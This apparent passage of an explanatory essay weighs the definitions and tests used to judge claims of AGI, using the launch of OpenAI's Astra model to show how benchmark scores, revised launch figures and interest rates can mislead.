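"Levels of AGI" rated the original ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI and said that "competent" AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. Separating these levels can resolve some disagreements. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI was already here is compatible with a critic's claim that it was far off, if they meant "emerging" AGI and the critic meant "competent" AGI. But a system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, so somebody still has to choose the tasks.

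Kahn describes a stricter method, which DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg proposed in March 2026. They list ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. To count as AGI, a system must at least match the median adult on all ten. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests measure worst.

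Matching the median sounds modest, but most people couldn't do it ten times over. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would be at or above the median on all of them. In reality they are related. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general factor $G$ and a separate factor $S_i$, all independent and following the same bell curve around zero, which makes every pair of scores correlate at 0.5. Someone is above the median on everything if every $S_i$ is greater than $-G$. That happens only when $-G$ is the smallest of eleven equally distributed numbers, so

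$$P(\text{above the median on all ten}) = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

About ten adults in eleven would therefore fail, so "human-level" here means a higher standard than an ordinary adult meets. The rule may still be sensible, because a system with one serious gap arguably isn't general.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead score a system on ten abilities, each worth ten points, and the total is its AGI score. They base the abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which also underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those scores predate Astra by about a year. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, but these account for only part of the total.

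The total score can also be misleading. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing new memories would score 90% but wouldn't qualify as AGI.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage partly because it was not allowed to use external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that using a strength to cover for a weakness creates a brittle illusion of general ability. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that they may have shown only that *some* AGIs would get full marks, while a definition requires that *all* of them would. A system that kept excellent notes might be generally intelligent and still score zero on long-term storage.

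Brockman agrees with the post. He told Stratechery that whether a model keeps its memories in its weights or writes them down is a detail, provided it can learn from its user and adapt. He is right that a user cares mainly about whether the system remembers. Testing that requires months of real use, because a model can keep a note and still fail to act on it. A test that bans notes is also useful, because it shows what the network can do alone.

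### The ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set the stakes at $2,000 from Marcus against $20,000 from Brundage. If money were the only motive, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take the bet. But the money will go to charity either way, and the result decides only whether it goes to Brundage's charity or Marcus's.

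A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, though a reasonable amount of tailoring is allowed for each task, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges are also supposed to consider what is feasible, so that AI doesn't lose a point merely because nobody tried the task.

The scores in the table for GPT-6 Astra, the main model in the September claims, are based on public evidence. "Untested" means the evidence doesn't show that the model has taken the test described in the bet.

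| Task | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Untested | None in the launch results |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Untested | 96–100% at finding items in very long texts, which doesn't require understanding a plot |
| Write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries | Untested | High rate of false answers in an independent test of knowledge |
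| Master the basics of almost any new video game | Untested | Near-perfect play in ARC Prize's simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Untested | Praise from a company that sells legal AI |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unmet | 74% and 58% on two software tests |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Untested | None in the launch results |
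| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Untested | None in the launch results |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries that shift a paradigm | Unmet | Better bounds on gaps between primes, a real advance but not a new paradigm |
| Turn proofs from the literature into computer-checkable form | Untested | Formalised the Navier–Stokes proof; the bet suggests 20 papers from different fields |

That makes none met, two unmet and eight untested. The untested tasks should not be counted as failures. A generous judge might already award the task on proofs, since formalising one very long new argument is probably harder than formalising most published ones, and the task on video games is close to being met. Marcus took a different view at the launch, saying in a comment quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Both views are possible because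 hardly anyone has run the tests, though it would take little effort to show a model next week's new films and ask it to explain the jokes.

Some of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks clearly go beyond what we expect of a person. By their own account, four suit ordinary adults, two require experts, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. A winner must do eight, so at least two must come from the last four. Larry McMurtry won a Pulitzer for a novel and shared an Oscar for a screenplay, but nobody would have expected him to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code too. Probably no one has ever been able to do eight of these tasks.

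Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of what a well-educated adult can do, but every reader of the list would fail it, so a system's failure proves little. The list makes more sense as a sufficient test for AGI, because a system that passed would have shown extraordinary breadth, and few people would still deny that it was general. The first four tasks, all of which are open, are a better test of whether Astra matches an ordinary adult.

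### How a good score can mislead

OpenAI's launch page for Astra is a good place to see what can go wrong between a test and a headline, partly because archived copies exist. Forlini compared them and found that several figures changed within hours:

| Figure | First copy, 3 September | After 5 p.m. that day | Later page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
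| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

For a short time, Astra's lead in mathematics over Anthropic's best model looked twice as large as before. Not every change helped OpenAI, since two Claude models' scores on a health test went up. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. This is plausible, because the FrontierMath percentages all fit a test of about 41 problems, and on a test that small, the fall from 87.8% to 78% would be a difference of only four problems.

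The name of a measure can also mislead. OpenAI's 4.2% "hallucination rate" probably refers to false statements about the model's own abilities, because OpenAI says elsewhere on the page that Astra makes about a third as many of these as Sol did. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis looked at factual questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measured how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. Astra did this 51% of the time, down from 92% for Sol. Astra improved on both measures, but the 51% is more relevant to someone who wants facts, such as those in an obituary, to be accurate.

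Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score even when every run is honest. OpenAI's page states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings for how long the model reasons. Suppose that a model's true score is 60% and that chance moves each run up or down by about three points. The best of five runs will on average be

$$60 + 1.16 \times 3 \approx 63.5\%$$

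In this invented example, an equally good rival that gets a single run will seem 3.5 points worse. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC Prize's games, and the published page gave 99.9%. The first score matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the second its result at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher-scoring setting.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, a practice known as benchmaxxing. They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on evaluation at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model and its settings often change until the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what they changed when they revise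 a score. Still, there is some reason for suspicion, because LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has admitted that the company "fudged" results for its Llama 4 model in 2025.

Contamination is harder to spot from outside. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The newer flaws may just have been harder, so the 61-point drop doesn't measure memorisation. But anyone who saw only the first score would have thought the problem solved. The second test also counts in Astra's favour, because Sol's score fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%.

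The most puzzling result is on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI published these figures on the same page as its record scores. An average can stay flat if models already score close to the maximum on many of its tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Sol already had 94.6%, so Astra's 96.0% could hardly raise the average.

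That isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also got worse at some things. According to TNW, its rating for long-horizon knowledge work rose by about 80 Elo points, the scale used for chess players, but its rating on a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks fell by about as much. Under the usual formula, a gap of 80 points means that the stronger side wins

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-80/400}} \approx 61\%$$

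of comparisons. So judges would prefer the older model's work about three times in five on the second test, which covers 44 occupations, as Live Science explains. It is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI created. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left one of its own economic-work benchmarks out of the launch. For a company whose charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, that was the most relevant kind of test to include.

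Soon afterwards, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private questions, which it said would help prevent gaming. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, even though the index keeps its name.

### What investors expect

People who buy bonds have money at stake and no benchmark to promote, so some economists look at interest rates. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia thinks real interest rates, which exclude inflation, are a better signal of AGI than share prices. The standard reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more:

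$$r \approx \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is the growth people expect, $\rho$ is how impatient they are, and $\theta$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb sets $\theta$ at about 1, so each extra percentage point of expected growth adds roughly a point to real rates. If investors believed forecasts of 10% growth, real rates would be around 10%.

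Roytburg reports that real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, but Halperin attributes only some of that to spending on AI, and Astra's launch added little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin says this suggests that the releases disappointed investors. It could also mean that the releases frightened some investors into buying safe government bonds, a reaction he mentions when discussing shares.

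Share prices are even harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's September post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. If AGI raised interest rates, it could lower the share price of a company that profits from it, because future profits would be worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 today at an interest rate of 2%, but about $39 at 10%.

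All this evidence concerns expected growth, and investors' expectations could be wrong. A machine could also be as intelligent as a person without causing much growth for years, if it were expensive to run or if the law kept it out of many jobs. Interest rates are therefore most relevant to OpenAI's charter definition, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. A machine that did so ought to change the economy eventually, and investors who saw it coming would have strong reasons to act early.

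### The panel that never had to decide

Under OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the expert panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, according to the text that Willison quotes. In February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it still applied.

The amendment two months later apparently ended the AGI clause. When asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman supported that reading, saying the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

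If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2025, Microsoft would have had a reason to challenge its evidence before a panel of experts. By September 2026, OpenAI could talk of an AGI era without putting any contract at risk, and no panel had to rule on its Astra model. Test designers, reporters and rivals had to check the claim instead, and most of them can't see how OpenAI trained the model.

### Questions for the next claim

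1. Which definition of AGI does the speaker mean, and did they commit to it before they saw the results?
2. Which system produced the evidence: the model on sale, that model in a special harness, or a different model that the company keeps to itself?
3. Which parts of the definition has nobody tested, and which relevant tests did the announcement leave out?
4. Who ran the tests, how many times and with what settings, and did the rival models get the same treatment?
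5. Could the questions, or close copies of them, have been in the training data?
6. How many people would pass the same test?
7. Who would lose money if the claim were true, and have they been able to check it?
8. What result would have led the speaker to say that this was not AGI?
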